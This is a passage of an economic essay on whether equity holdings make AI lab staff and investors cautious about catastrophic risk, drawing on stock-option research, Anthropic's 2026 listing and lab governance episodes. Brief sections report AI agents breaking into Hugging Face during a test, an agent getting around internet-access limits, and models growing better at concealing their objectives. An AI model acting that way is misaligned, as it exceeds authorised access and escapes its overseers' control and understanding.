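| What she does | Effect on the company | Effect on her shares |
|---|---|---|
| Earns it an extra $30 million | $30 million gained | $1,000 gained |
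| Prevents a $3 billion accident | $3 billion saved | $100,000 saved |
| Makes that accident less likely by 1 in 1,000 | $3 million saved on average | $100 saved on average |
| Delays a release, costing $300 million | $300 million lost | $10,000 lost |

Her share of the harm to the public is even smaller. If the company caused the $100 trillion pandemic, she would lose at most $50 million, or one two-millionth of the damage.

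Small personal losses can outweigh these amounts. If objecting to a release lost her a promotion worth $50,000, her objection would have to save the company $1.5 billion on average before her shares made up for it. The same arithmetic weakens the case that equity makes ordinary staff reckless, since cutting corners to earn the company $30 million brings her only $1,000. In both cases, her manager's opinion of her probably matters more to her than her shares do.

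Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, asked whether companies could sensibly use options to motivate ordinary employees. Employees who dislike risk value options at less than the options cost the company, so options make sense as an incentive only if they produce enough extra value to cover the difference. Oyer and Schaefer calculated how productive the extra effort would have to be to justify the grants that companies actually made to middle managers.

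One company in Oyer and Schaefer's data had more than 10,000 employees and was worth more than $50 billion. It gave a new middle manager options worth $272,000, about three years' salary but only about one part in 900,000 of the company. In their basic model, the grant was worthwhile as an incentive only if it led her to create another $63,500 of value a year through effort that cost her about two cents. The effort had to be that small because her own share of the $63,500 was at most seven cents. Oyer and Schaefer thought it implausible both that so little effort could create so much value and that the company had no better way to reward her for it. In an earlier draft, Oyer and Schaefer (2001) found that in any company with about ten or more workers, options barely affect the incentives of employees below the highest executives.

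They allow one exception that could matter a lot for AI safety. Options may work as an incentive when employees can do something that greatly affects the company's value, is easy for them and is hard for the company to observe. Reporting a worrying test result might qualify. As a fraction of the company, our researcher's stake is also about thirty times as large as the middle manager's. If speaking up reduced the company's chance of collapse by 1 in 1,000, it would be worth $50,000 to her. But few people have that much influence, and speaking up is easy only if managers welcome it.

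Oyer and Schaefer conclude that companies give options widely because options attract optimists and discourage employees from leaving. At 205 of the 216 companies they examined, a moderately risk-averse employee who expects the share price to rise by 25% a year would prefer the actual mix of salary and options to cash that cost the company the same amount. This somewhat supports the earlier suggestion that equity ends up with the people who see the least danger, although optimism about a share price isn't the same as optimism about safety.

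### What colleagues want

Equity may have more influence through groups than through individuals. Suppose our researcher works in a team of 300 people with stakes like hers. Together they own 1% of the company, so an accident that cuts the company's value by $3 billion costs them $30 million, or $100,000 each. None of them can prevent most accidents alone, but any of them can tell a careless colleague to repeat a test.

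This kind of peer pressure may help explain the results of *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, which links wider use of employee options to lower injury rates. To test whether the options caused the improvement, the study used an accounting change that made companies count options as an expense. The effect was larger where employees could more easily leave the effort to others, which is where we'd expect pressure from colleagues to help most. The paper attributes the improvement to better cooperation and to employees staying longer. This evidence suggests that even a tiny share of a company can affect safety. But workplace injuries hurt employees and their friends, and colleagues may be less vigilant about harm to strangers.

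The same team could also pressure a colleague to keep quiet. If her public warning took 10% off the share price, each of the 300 would lose $5 million, fifty times as much as each would lose from the $3 billion accident. They would expect to gain financially from the warning only if they thought it prevented a collapse that was more than 10% likely. Even if nobody threatened her, knowing that the warning would cost her friends $1.5 billion could keep her quiet.

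*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) tests for this effect at companies accused of publishing false accounts. While they were misreporting, these companies granted ordinary employees more options than similar companies did, and more than they granted in other years. Fortune (2017) reports that the study covered 663 companies that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. Their option grants were 14% higher during the alleged misconduct and fell by 32% afterwards. Companies with no whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those with one.

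Call and colleagues suggest that managers use options to discourage whistleblowing, even though a 2010 American law offers whistleblowers financial rewards. Rajgopal said in a Columbia Business School press release that even a small increase in stock-based pay can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing.

The evidence doesn't quite establish that. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and said further research would have to rule out other explanations. For example, fast-growing companies may grant more options and also be more tempted to exaggerate their profits. Whistleblowers may also be less common where the misconduct is milder or fewer people know about it. On the other hand, the study includes only companies that ended up facing litigation, so it would miss any other company where options kept everyone quiet and nobody outside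 noticed.

In theory, stock could also encourage people to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* explains that long-term shareholders benefit when someone stops a fraud before it gets out of control. But it cites a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman in which unrestricted stock, which people can sell straight away, reduced whistleblowing. This makes sense, because someone who can sell soon gains more from keeping the price high for a few months than from protecting the company's long-term value.

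The argument that equity encourages caution is especially weak for accounting fraud, because the fraud is meant to keep the share price up and exposing it brings the price down. A warning about a dangerous model might instead protect the share price, if it came early enough for the company to fix the problem quietly. Staff with shares would then have a reason to tell their managers, but also a strong reason not to go to regulators or the press if the managers ignored them.

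How much this matters may depend on what the managers want. In *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality*, Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2022) studied the staff who prepare companies' accounts. They found that these employees' incentives were more strongly linked to the quality of the accounts where senior executives had more to gain from misreporting. Staff at two AI labs could therefore hold identical shares but behave quite differently, depending on how much their leaders stood to gain from a quick release.

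## How much AI lab staff hold and how soon they can sell

The engineer with $10 million in shares and the researcher with $50 million are invented, but holdings of that size would be plausible at Anthropic. The company listed on November 19, 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, its 5,300 employees held $232 billion of equity, or roughly $44 million each on average, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026).

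### What the $232 billion includes

Anthropic's employee equity was worth $232.5 billion at the IPO price. That total comes from the prospectus, the document a company must publish before it lists, and covers 1.774 billion shares under stock options and 1.027 billion under restricted stock units, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the same shares were worth over $270 billion, Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*.

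Staff have to pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) notes that the total doesn't include this cost, but deducting it removes only about $5 billion. It matters more that much of the equity doesn't belong to staff yet. According to NDTV Profit, they hadn't met the service condition for their restricted stock units by the day of the listing. On September 30, staff had paper gains of $119 billion on their options, of which $73 billion had vested, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. If the same proportion of the options had vested by the listing, about $87 billion of the total already belonged to staff, and they would have to keep working at Anthropic to get the other $140 billion.

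Unvested shares, like vested ones, give an employee a reason to help the company survive. But she loses unvested shares if she resigns in protest or a manager fires her for making trouble, so they may also discourage her from objecting to a dangerous release.

The total leaves out the seven co-founders' stakes, as Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) notes, and any shares that staff obtained earlier by exercising options. But some of the options may belong to former employees. The $44 million average is therefore only a rough guide.

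### Who holds the most

Published figures for what individual employees hold are estimates, because the prospectus doesn't disclose their holdings. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million, 2,800 hold more than $10 million and nearly 600 hold more than $100 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. If so, the median employee holds a little over $10 million, far less than the average.

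Other estimates are lower. Fore cites an estimate that at least 400 early hires hold $100 million or more. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million, but it counts only vested equity and assumes a slightly lower valuation. The Business Times notes that Reuters could not verify Hill's or Sacra's model.

In all the estimates, early hires have the most. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024. According to Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, someone who received options on $1 million of stock that year would now have, on average, about $66 million of stock once it vests.

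Like the old option in the earlier example, these options now behave almost exactly like shares. If a successful release would raise the share price by 20%, someone with a vested option at the average exercise price of $2.91 breaks even at a 17.2% risk of catastrophe, and a shareholder breaks even at 16.7%.

The co-founders hold about $19.9 billion each, according to Fore. Together that is $139 billion, slightly less than the rounded $150 billion used earlier.

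### When Anthropic staff can sell

Companies usually make insiders wait three to six months after a listing before selling shares. Anthropic instead lets its staff sell in stages. Suppose all of our engineer's $10 million has vested and the share price stays the same.

1. From the first day of trading, she can sell 10% of her shares, for $1 million.
2. After Anthropic publishes its results for 2026, early in 2027, she can sell another 35%, for $3.5 million. Mint describes these as the first quarterly results, but Fore and The Business Times both refer to the results for the full year.
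3. She can probably start selling the remaining 55%, worth $5.5 million, in spring 2027. Financial Express lists a release of up to 3 billion shares, the largest in the schedule, after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first. The 180 days end on about May 17. This fits a report in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.
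4. Once the first two opportunities have passed, she can sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, a written schedule that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance.

Mint reports that staff can set up these plans only during a five-day window around each quarter's results. American rules require at least 30 days between setting up a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60. Other large technology companies usually require only senior people to use such plans. The plans are meant to prevent insider trading and impulsive sales, and to let executives speak more openly to staff.

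The plans can also strengthen or weaken the argument for caution. Suppose the engineer sees a frightening test result in June 2027 and has no plan in place. She may have to wait until August to set one up and until October to sell. Because she can't quietly sell before the public finds out, she has a stronger reason to get the problem fixed. But if she had already scheduled monthly sales through the summer, she would gain by keeping quiet until they were complete.

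Staff may choose not to sell as soon as they can. Financial Express reports that staff and other insiders could sell at most 316 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the listing price, and stresses that this is a limit rather than a forecast. Gulf News reports that the shares fell by as much as 10% before trading opened on November 20 and attributes the fall to fears of insider selling. Technology shares were also falling in Asia and America.

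Staff can also raise cash by borrowing against their shares. An ordinary loan doesn't protect them if the shares become worthless, though, because they would still have to repay it.

The co-founders must wait longer to sell most of their shares. Each planned to sell just over 3.3 million shares in the listing, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*. At $83 a share, that is about $280 million, but less than 1.5% of what each owned. Financial Express reports that they can transfer up to 29% of the rest from about mid-May 2027 and the remainder by about November 18, 2027.

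The people with the most influence over Anthropic, who also control just over half of the votes, have to keep most of their shares the longest. Someone who wanted equity to encourage caution would choose this arrangement. Its effect may be weaker than the size of their stakes suggests, because $280 million is enough to live on very comfortably if the company collapses.

### Staff who cashed out before a listing

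According to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026), staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. In an October 2025 tender offer, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees reportedly sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each (Mint, *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*).

OpenAI had raised the limit on how much each person could sell from $10 million to $30 million because investors wanted more shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Only staff who had held their shares for at least two years could sell. About 75 people sold the full $30 million, and together they received roughly a third of the sale's proceeds.

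OpenAI completed another tender offer in August 2026, for about $7 billion at a company valuation of $852 billion. 李's *IPO前再套现* puts the total from three such sales at more than $15 billion and reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock listing in June. The listing may slip to 2027, according to Сарычева's *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*. Until OpenAI publishes its filing, outsiders can't calculate its staff's total holding as they can for Anthropic.

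Under the $30 million limit, an engineer with $40 million in shares could have sold most of them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a court that his shares were worth roughly $30 billion, so selling $30 million would have reduced his stake by only 0.1%. Tender offers like this one can therefore free ordinary staff from the fear of losing everything while leaving the company's leaders almost fully exposed to a fall in its value. Many of the 600 probably kept some shares too, which would put them in the position that seemed most worrying in theory, with enough cash to feel safe and enough shares to profit from a risky release.

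Anthropic's early sales were more restrictive. In May 2025 it offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone with at least two years at the company, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. It planned a much larger sale of $5 billion to $6 billion in 2026, Dataconomy reports.

Selling early did little to reduce some people's exposure, because the shares they kept rose so much. The 2025 purchase valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and the listing valued it at about 24 times as much. The share price rose less, because the company issued new shares in the meantime. Suppose an employee sold $2 million of her $10 million in shares in 2025 and the rest then rose tenfold. She would have $80 million in the company and $2 million outside it, so about 98% of her wealth would be at risk, up from 80% just after the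 sale.

### Staff at labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are part of companies that have long been publicly traded, so their staff can sell shares soon after they vest, except during blackout periods, when the company forbids trading. An employee who always sells this way has only unvested shares at stake. Even employees with the largest pay packages, such as the $300 million packages Meta offered some top researchers in 2025, can move their money into other investments as their shares vest.

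xAI belongs to SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 at $135 a share. The first release of insiders' shares, in August, more than doubled the number that the public could trade, and another 12.9 billion shares will follow by mid-2027, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. These figures cover all SpaceX shareholders, including people who build rockets, so they don't show how much xAI's own staff can sell. Waiting had a cost for those who couldn't sell at once. By July 23 the price had fallen to $118.24, as The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reports.

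Being part of a larger company has another effect, which favors caution. Suppose AI makes up a quarter of the parent company's value, and releasing a model early would add 20% to the value of the AI business, raising the parent's shares by only 5%. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the whole company, its owners would break even at a 4.8% risk, compared with 16.7% for owners of a standalone AI company, because they would be risking several other businesses for a gain in one. If the catastrophe would destroy only the AI business, the parent's owners would also break even at 16.7%. A large parent can also pay for more harm before it runs out of money.

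The lab's staff may care less about this than other shareholders do, because staff can sell their shares. They may also have less reason to fear a rival winning. The Information reports that Google held $94.1 billion of SpaceX stock in July 2026, so Google's shareholders, including its staff, would gain a little if xAI did well.

### When the danger comes

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI could lead to new bioweapons and could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control", according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Nobody knows when such dangers will be greatest, so the table shows who would still own shares if the company collapsed on different dates. It assumes that everyone sells as fast as the rules seem to allow. It counts only vested shares and excludes those the co-founders sold in the listing.

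| If the company collapsed in | Shares staff would still hold | Shares co-founders would still hold |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 90% | 100% |
| March 2027 | 55% | 100% |
| September 2027 | none | 71% |
| Spring 2028 | none | none |

Staff who think the worst danger will come within months of the listing therefore have a lot to lose financially. Those who expect it in 2028 or later can sell all their vested shares before then. Unvested shares keep staff exposed for longer. If an engineer received a four-year award in autumn 2026 that vests in equal yearly parts, a quarter of it would still be unvested in summer 2030.

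As at DuPont, the financial incentive to avoid harm depends more on the delay between a decision and the harm it causes than on the date of the harm. If a model released in January 2027 caused a disaster within weeks, its makers would still hold most of their shares when the company's value fell, but if the disaster took three years to develop, they could have sold long before. A one-year lock-up therefore gives the co-founders little financial reason to worry about harms that take much longer to appear, unless they want to keep their shares anyway.

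### Shares promised to charity

Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledged shares are worth a combined $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL, and each founder would keep about $4 billion. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reports that, according to the company's listing documents, the pledges aren't legally binding and the founders can withdraw them and keep the shares.

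According to Takvim, at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees have promised to give away 10% of their income through the organisation Giving What We Can. To encourage donations, Anthropic also matches the shares that staff pledge. People who joined before May 17, 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company gives three for each one they pledge. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, and the company gives one for each. About half of the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

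People who give their shares away have less private wealth to gain from a reckless release, but they may care a great deal about how much the charity receives. Suppose our researcher joined early and irrevocably pledges $25 million of her $50 million in shares. Anthropic adds $75 million, so the charity will receive $100 million if the price holds. A successful release would add $5 million to the value of the shares she keeps and $20 million to the value of the charity's.

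The pledge can also weaken her financial reason to avoid risk. Her second $25 million would improve her own life much less than the first, but it might pay for just as many malaria nets. If she values every dollar for the charity equally, she breaks even on the charity's shares at a 16.7% risk of catastrophe. Counting only her private wealth, and assuming logarithmic utility, she breaks even at 5.1%, up from 4.4% before the pledge. Her overall threshold would lie between these two figures, depending on how much she cares about the charity.

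This calculation leaves out her concern for the victims. People who give away half their wealth probably care more about strangers than most people do. That concern may outweigh the change in their financial incentives, though it doesn't come from holding equity.

Takvim reports that some early staff hope to spend their wealth on reducing existential risks from AI. Their concern about these risks gives them a good reason not to create them. But they may also persuade themselves that a profitable release is the responsible choice because a higher share price will pay for more safety research.

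Once a charity has sold donated Anthropic shares, it keeps the money even if Anthropic collapses, so the donor no longer has a reason to protect the share price for the charity's sake. Some OpenAI staff have put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that commit the assets to charity before the donor chooses which causes to support.

Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, to a public benefit fund. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that the company will own the fund outright. The fund could help many people if Anthropic does well, but while it holds only Anthropic shares, it couldn't compensate victims of a disaster that made those shares worthless.

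## How staff and investors at AI labs have behaved

AI labs have already faced several decisions in which caution threatened to cost their shareholders money. How staff and investors acted in those cases is the most direct evidence available about the labs themselves. But people had many possible motives each time, and outsiders can rarely see what stake each person held.

### OpenAI staff and the share sale of 2023

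In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and told staff little more than that he hadn't been consistently candid with the board. A nonprofit controlled the company, so the directors had no duty to increase profits. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor that had promised them all jobs, unless Altman returned. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

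The staff had a lot of money at stake that week because investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier in the year. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that after the dismissal, outside investors started to pull out of such purchases and considered valuing the shares at zero. The sale closed in February 2024, with Altman back in charge.

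The chapter argues that equity turned employees and Microsoft into "superstakeholders", who want profit as much as any shareholder but have far more power. OpenAI protected its board against shareholders who might vote or sue, but not against staff who could cripple the company by leaving. Employees on salary alone usually prefer a stable company, since they could lose their jobs if a gamble failed and would gain little if it succeeded. Equity gives them a share of the gains, and AI developers have little reason to fear losing their jobs because many other companies want to hire them.

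Suppose an employee had shares worth $5 million at the new price. If Altman stayed away and OpenAI's value fell back to $29 billion, her shares would be worth $1.8 million. Suppose she also thought that his dismissal had removed a risk of catastrophe and that his return would bring it back. She would still expect to gain financially from his return if that risk were below 64%.

If equity makes staff cautious, those who thought Altman was dangerous should have backed the board. Critics would expect staff to protect the share sale, and their actions did protect it. However, the board hadn't told them that a disaster was likely, so they may not have thought they were choosing between safety and money. Anyone who wanted to keep the company from collapsing would have done the same. Staff may also have liked Altman, resented an unexplained decision or felt pressure from colleagues. The chapter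 acknowledges that it can only speculate.

So many OpenAI employees joined the November 2023 threat to quit that the size of someone's stake probably explains little about who joined. A fair test would compare employees who held equity with colleagues who knew the same things but had none. Altman had told the US Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, so a shareholding is a poor explanation for his strategy.

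### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. In September it paused more training after another agent got around limits on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

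OpenAI's response is what we'd expect if its owners feared they would lose more from another break-in than from a delay. Critics of this view would expect OpenAI to stop briefly and resume as soon as it could. They can point out that OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on August 28 and began releasing an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later. But OpenAI also shelved a finished model, which is a larger sacrifice than a two-week pause and harder for critics to explain.

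OpenAI's leaders also had reasons to pause unrelated to shares. They may have been frightened by what their agents did, and a US senator had opened an investigation into the break-in. We don't know what a similar lab would have done if it paid its staff only in cash, because the leading labs all pay partly in equity.

The incidents don't seem to have lowered the valuation OpenAI sought from investors. Its tender offer in August, after the break-in, used the same $852 billion valuation as its funding round in March. On September 29 Bloomberg reported that it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That was only a target, though, and OpenAI's fast revenue growth could have hidden a loss. If investors would otherwise have valued it at $1.5 trillion, the incidents and pauses would have cost shareholders about 7%.

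If investors did ignore both the break-in and the pauses, owners lost almost nothing from either. That makes a pause easy to choose, but it also gives owners little reason to prevent the next accident. This weakens the defender's reply that smaller accidents will make a company more careful before a catastrophe.

Altman said in September that safety concerns would keep OpenAI from listing its shares in 2026, according to Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026). The delay keeps more of the staff's wealth in the company for longer. It may also have suited OpenAI commercially, since investors were nervous about AI shares that autumn.

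### The staff letter

More than 1,100 staff at AI companies have called for a coordinated slowdown in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They may want to protect their shares from a disaster, but a coordinated slowdown would also cost shareholders less than any other kind, because no lab would lose customers to a faster rival. An employee who cared only about her shares could therefore sign the letter and still oppose her own company slowing down alone.

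Signing also takes less sacrifice than resigning or refusing to work on a model. There are only about a fifth as many signatories as Anthropic employees, so most AI lab staff probably haven't signed. It would help to know whether people with more unsold shares were more likely to sign than colleagues in the same jobs who had already sold. Even that might not show whether the shares influenced them, because people who worry about AI might have chosen to sell earlier, or to keep their shares and give them away.

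### What staff say about their own shares

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic to work on the character of its Claude models, has explained publicly why he accepted equity. He acknowledges that it creates a conflict of interest between money and safety, especially for leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence. He plans to accept the shares for now but manage his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose value. He may give them up later if his role or his view of the risks changes. He wants the money partly to donate and partly for ordinary reasons, such as security and helping his family.

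Carlsmith describes equity as a temptation to be less careful, as critics of the idea that equity encourages caution would expect. If that idea were right, we might expect him to mention a fear of losing his shares in a disaster. But he was answering a question about conflicts of interest, which may have shaped his answer.

An Anthropic colleague who also holds equity thought their stake had very little effect on them. They couldn't recall ever thinking about it when arguing inside the company for something that would cost Anthropic money, and suspected that friends and the workplace were much stronger sources of bias. This fits the earlier arithmetic, which gave an ordinary employee only a tiny financial reason to act either way. Others objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. This is fair, especially since experiments suggest that people can persuade themselves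 a profitable risk is small.

The discussion also suggested that equity could make a warning more persuasive if colleagues know that acting on it would cost the speaker money too. This would help someone who already wants to be careful, but it would not motivate anyone else to be.

Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, is the clearest case of someone giving up equity over safety. He gave up the shares in order to leave, so the prospect of owning them didn't keep him quiet, though critics would say he could speak freely because he no longer had Anthropic shares to protect. He still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. On the day Anthropic listed, he joined a protest outside its headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega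 IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports. Such a ban would presumably hurt OpenAI's shares too, so he was arguing against his own financial interest.

Fear for people's lives explains Coxon's conduct better than equity does. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, and had presumably received their shares by then. That might mean unvested equity delays resignations, but it might equally mean people need years to become worried enough to leave. We also can't observe the employees who share Coxon's fears but have stayed.

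Many current lab staff seem worried about safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described the debates within the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. The article came out five days after Anthropic's listing, when its staff still couldn't sell most of their shares. So owning a large stake doesn't prevent people from seeing danger or from telling a journalist about it anonymously.

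Employees who knew what releasing the models could mean also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Critics of the argument that equity encourages caution would expect this fear, because executives have much larger stakes than staff. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and might hold back "even when it costs us". Because the interviews were anonymous, we can't tell from them how much equity each person had, or whether colleagues with less were more worried.

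Some people favour keeping the most capable models inside the companies and selling products for particular fields, such as science. Shareholders might then keep much of the profit from a model too dangerous to release. But as Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out to Mills, keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved unreleased models.

### Investors who read the warnings and bought

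In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also disclosed that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for the company to measure whether they are safe.

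Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thought Anthropic's prospectus played down existential risk. He found only brief mentions of it and concluded that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

When Anthropic went public, investors paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 the company had expected, and the first trades were at $111.50, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*. The shares ended the day 17% above the listing price, although the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 2%.

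If a financial stake makes people cautious, we might expect investors to have demanded a discount or firmer promises about safety. Critics would expect them to buy, since they can lose only what they invest and could gain far more. We can't tell from the price which view is right. An investor who doesn't mind risk would pay $83 for a share that is certain to be worth $83, or for one that has a 25% chance of becoming worthless and is otherwise worth about $111. So the high price might mean that investors saw little danger, or that they expected huge profits if all went well.

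Comments from analysts and a fund manager suggest that investors weren't thinking much about catastrophe. An analyst at the rating agency S&P said the end of civilisation doesn't usually come up in meetings, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, saw the warnings as good publicity before a listing, because if AI is that powerful, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. The fund manager Mark Malek worried more about ordinary failures, such as the faulty update that wiped out a good part of the security company CrowdStrike's market value. That is a reason to expect shareholders to press for reliable products, though not necessarily for protection against rare disasters.

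Mowshowitz put the return on Anthropic's riskier debt at about 8.5% and thought this was fair compared with other companies' bonds. If he is right, lenders weren't charging much extra for the dangers in the prospectus either, though we might expect them to worry more because they don't share in the profits of a successful gamble.

At the opening bell, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The shares still rose above the listing price. Investors may have liked the promise or expected it to cost them little. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did, which supports the second explanation.

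### How share prices reacted to a slowdown

Market prices give a better measure of what investors thought about delay. Over the weekend of September 12, 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The table shows how prices moved during trading the following Monday. The figures come from Reuters, except for the last row, which comes from *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026).

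| Shares | Change on September 14 |
|---|---|
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | down as much as 13.2% |
| Philadelphia index of chip companies | down 5.1% |
| Nvidia | down 3.6% |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | down 1.6% |
| Nasdaq 100 index | down 1.2% |
| Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet | up |

Amodei had also warned that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If investors had mainly feared that kind of disaster, shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet should have fallen too. Roytburg argues that investors were separating companies that depend on endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. On that day, talk of a slowdown hurt the labs' suppliers more than the large companies that have their own labs.

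A coordinated slowdown may therefore cost those companies' owners little. If the whole 1.6% fall in SpaceX's shares was the cost of slowing down, its owners would break even at a 1.6% risk of catastrophe, far below the 16.7% in our main example. But SpaceX has other large businesses, its shares barely did worse than the Nasdaq 100, and investors may have doubted that a slowdown would happen. The fall in SoftBank's shares suggests that investors expected OpenAI's owners to lose much more, although SoftBank also owns many other things.

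Share prices moved less after OpenAI's September pause. On September 28 the German chipmaker Infineon was down about 1% and South Korea's SK Hynix more than 4%, according to finanzen.at's *Tech-Aktien unter Druck* (2026). The report mentions the pause alongside bad news from the Middle East and general doubts about how fast the industry could keep growing, so we can't tell how much of the fall the pause caused.

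Broader research doesn't fill the gap. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to test whether American shares that are more exposed to AI risks earn different returns. The answer varied between the four kinds of risk it could track: privacy and security, misinformation, deliberate misuse, and social and environmental harm. It did not cover the danger of AI escaping human control. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched AI incidents to what the companies involved had told their investors, and found that the disclosures covered only half of the incidents. It left the effect of incidents on share prices to future research. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when their agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer, so there was no daily share price to measure.

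### Why prices say little about extinction

Share prices could in principle reveal how much investors fear a catastrophe whose damages a lab could pay, or one whose damages would exceed what it could pay. Someone who expects Anthropic to ruin itself can sell its shares and hold cash or another company's shares instead. Selling wouldn't protect her from a terminal catastrophe, because the cash and other shares would be no use to her either.

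Suppose that if humanity survives the next year, a $100 share will be worth $110 and $100 in savings will grow to $104. If humanity dies out, both will be worthless. At a 1% risk of extinction, the share is worth $108.90 on average and the savings $102.96. At a 20% risk, the averages are $88 and $83.20. The share is worth about 6% more in both cases, so an investor who becomes much more afraid of extinction still has no financial reason to sell it. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Anthropic, whose shares and bonds would "perform identically" if its AI killed everyone.

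Investors have reasoned like this about nuclear war. A 2022 Daily Maverick article discusses the strategist Peter Berezin, who put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear conflict in the coming year at 10% but still advised investors to keep their shares. The article argues that this risk reduces the real value of shares, because it makes a future without profits more likely. If investors are in denial about the risk, shares may be overpriced.

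That is a good reason not to take high prices as evidence of safety. But it doesn't let us infer the risk of extinction from one company's price, because every other company faces the same risk. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* that interest rates would be more informative. People who expected the world to end soon would see less point in saving, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. Even interest rates could fail to reflect the risk, however. One reader replied that clients don't pay fund managers to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

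## Proposals to change pay, liability and control

Labs could change how they pay people, governments could change who owes damages, and either could give decision-making power to people who own no shares. Each proposal addresses some, but not all, of the objections to relying on equity.

### Cash for the people who judge risk

In 2024, Adam Scholl proposed paying risk evaluators in cash. An evaluator with no shares would lose no money if her warning delayed a release.

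Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the best objection he knew of was that a warning is more convincing when it costs the person who gives it. Colleagues may also listen more to an evaluator whose pay is like theirs, because she seems to be one of them rather than a member of a rival safety camp. He still favoured cash, given how AI companies actually work.

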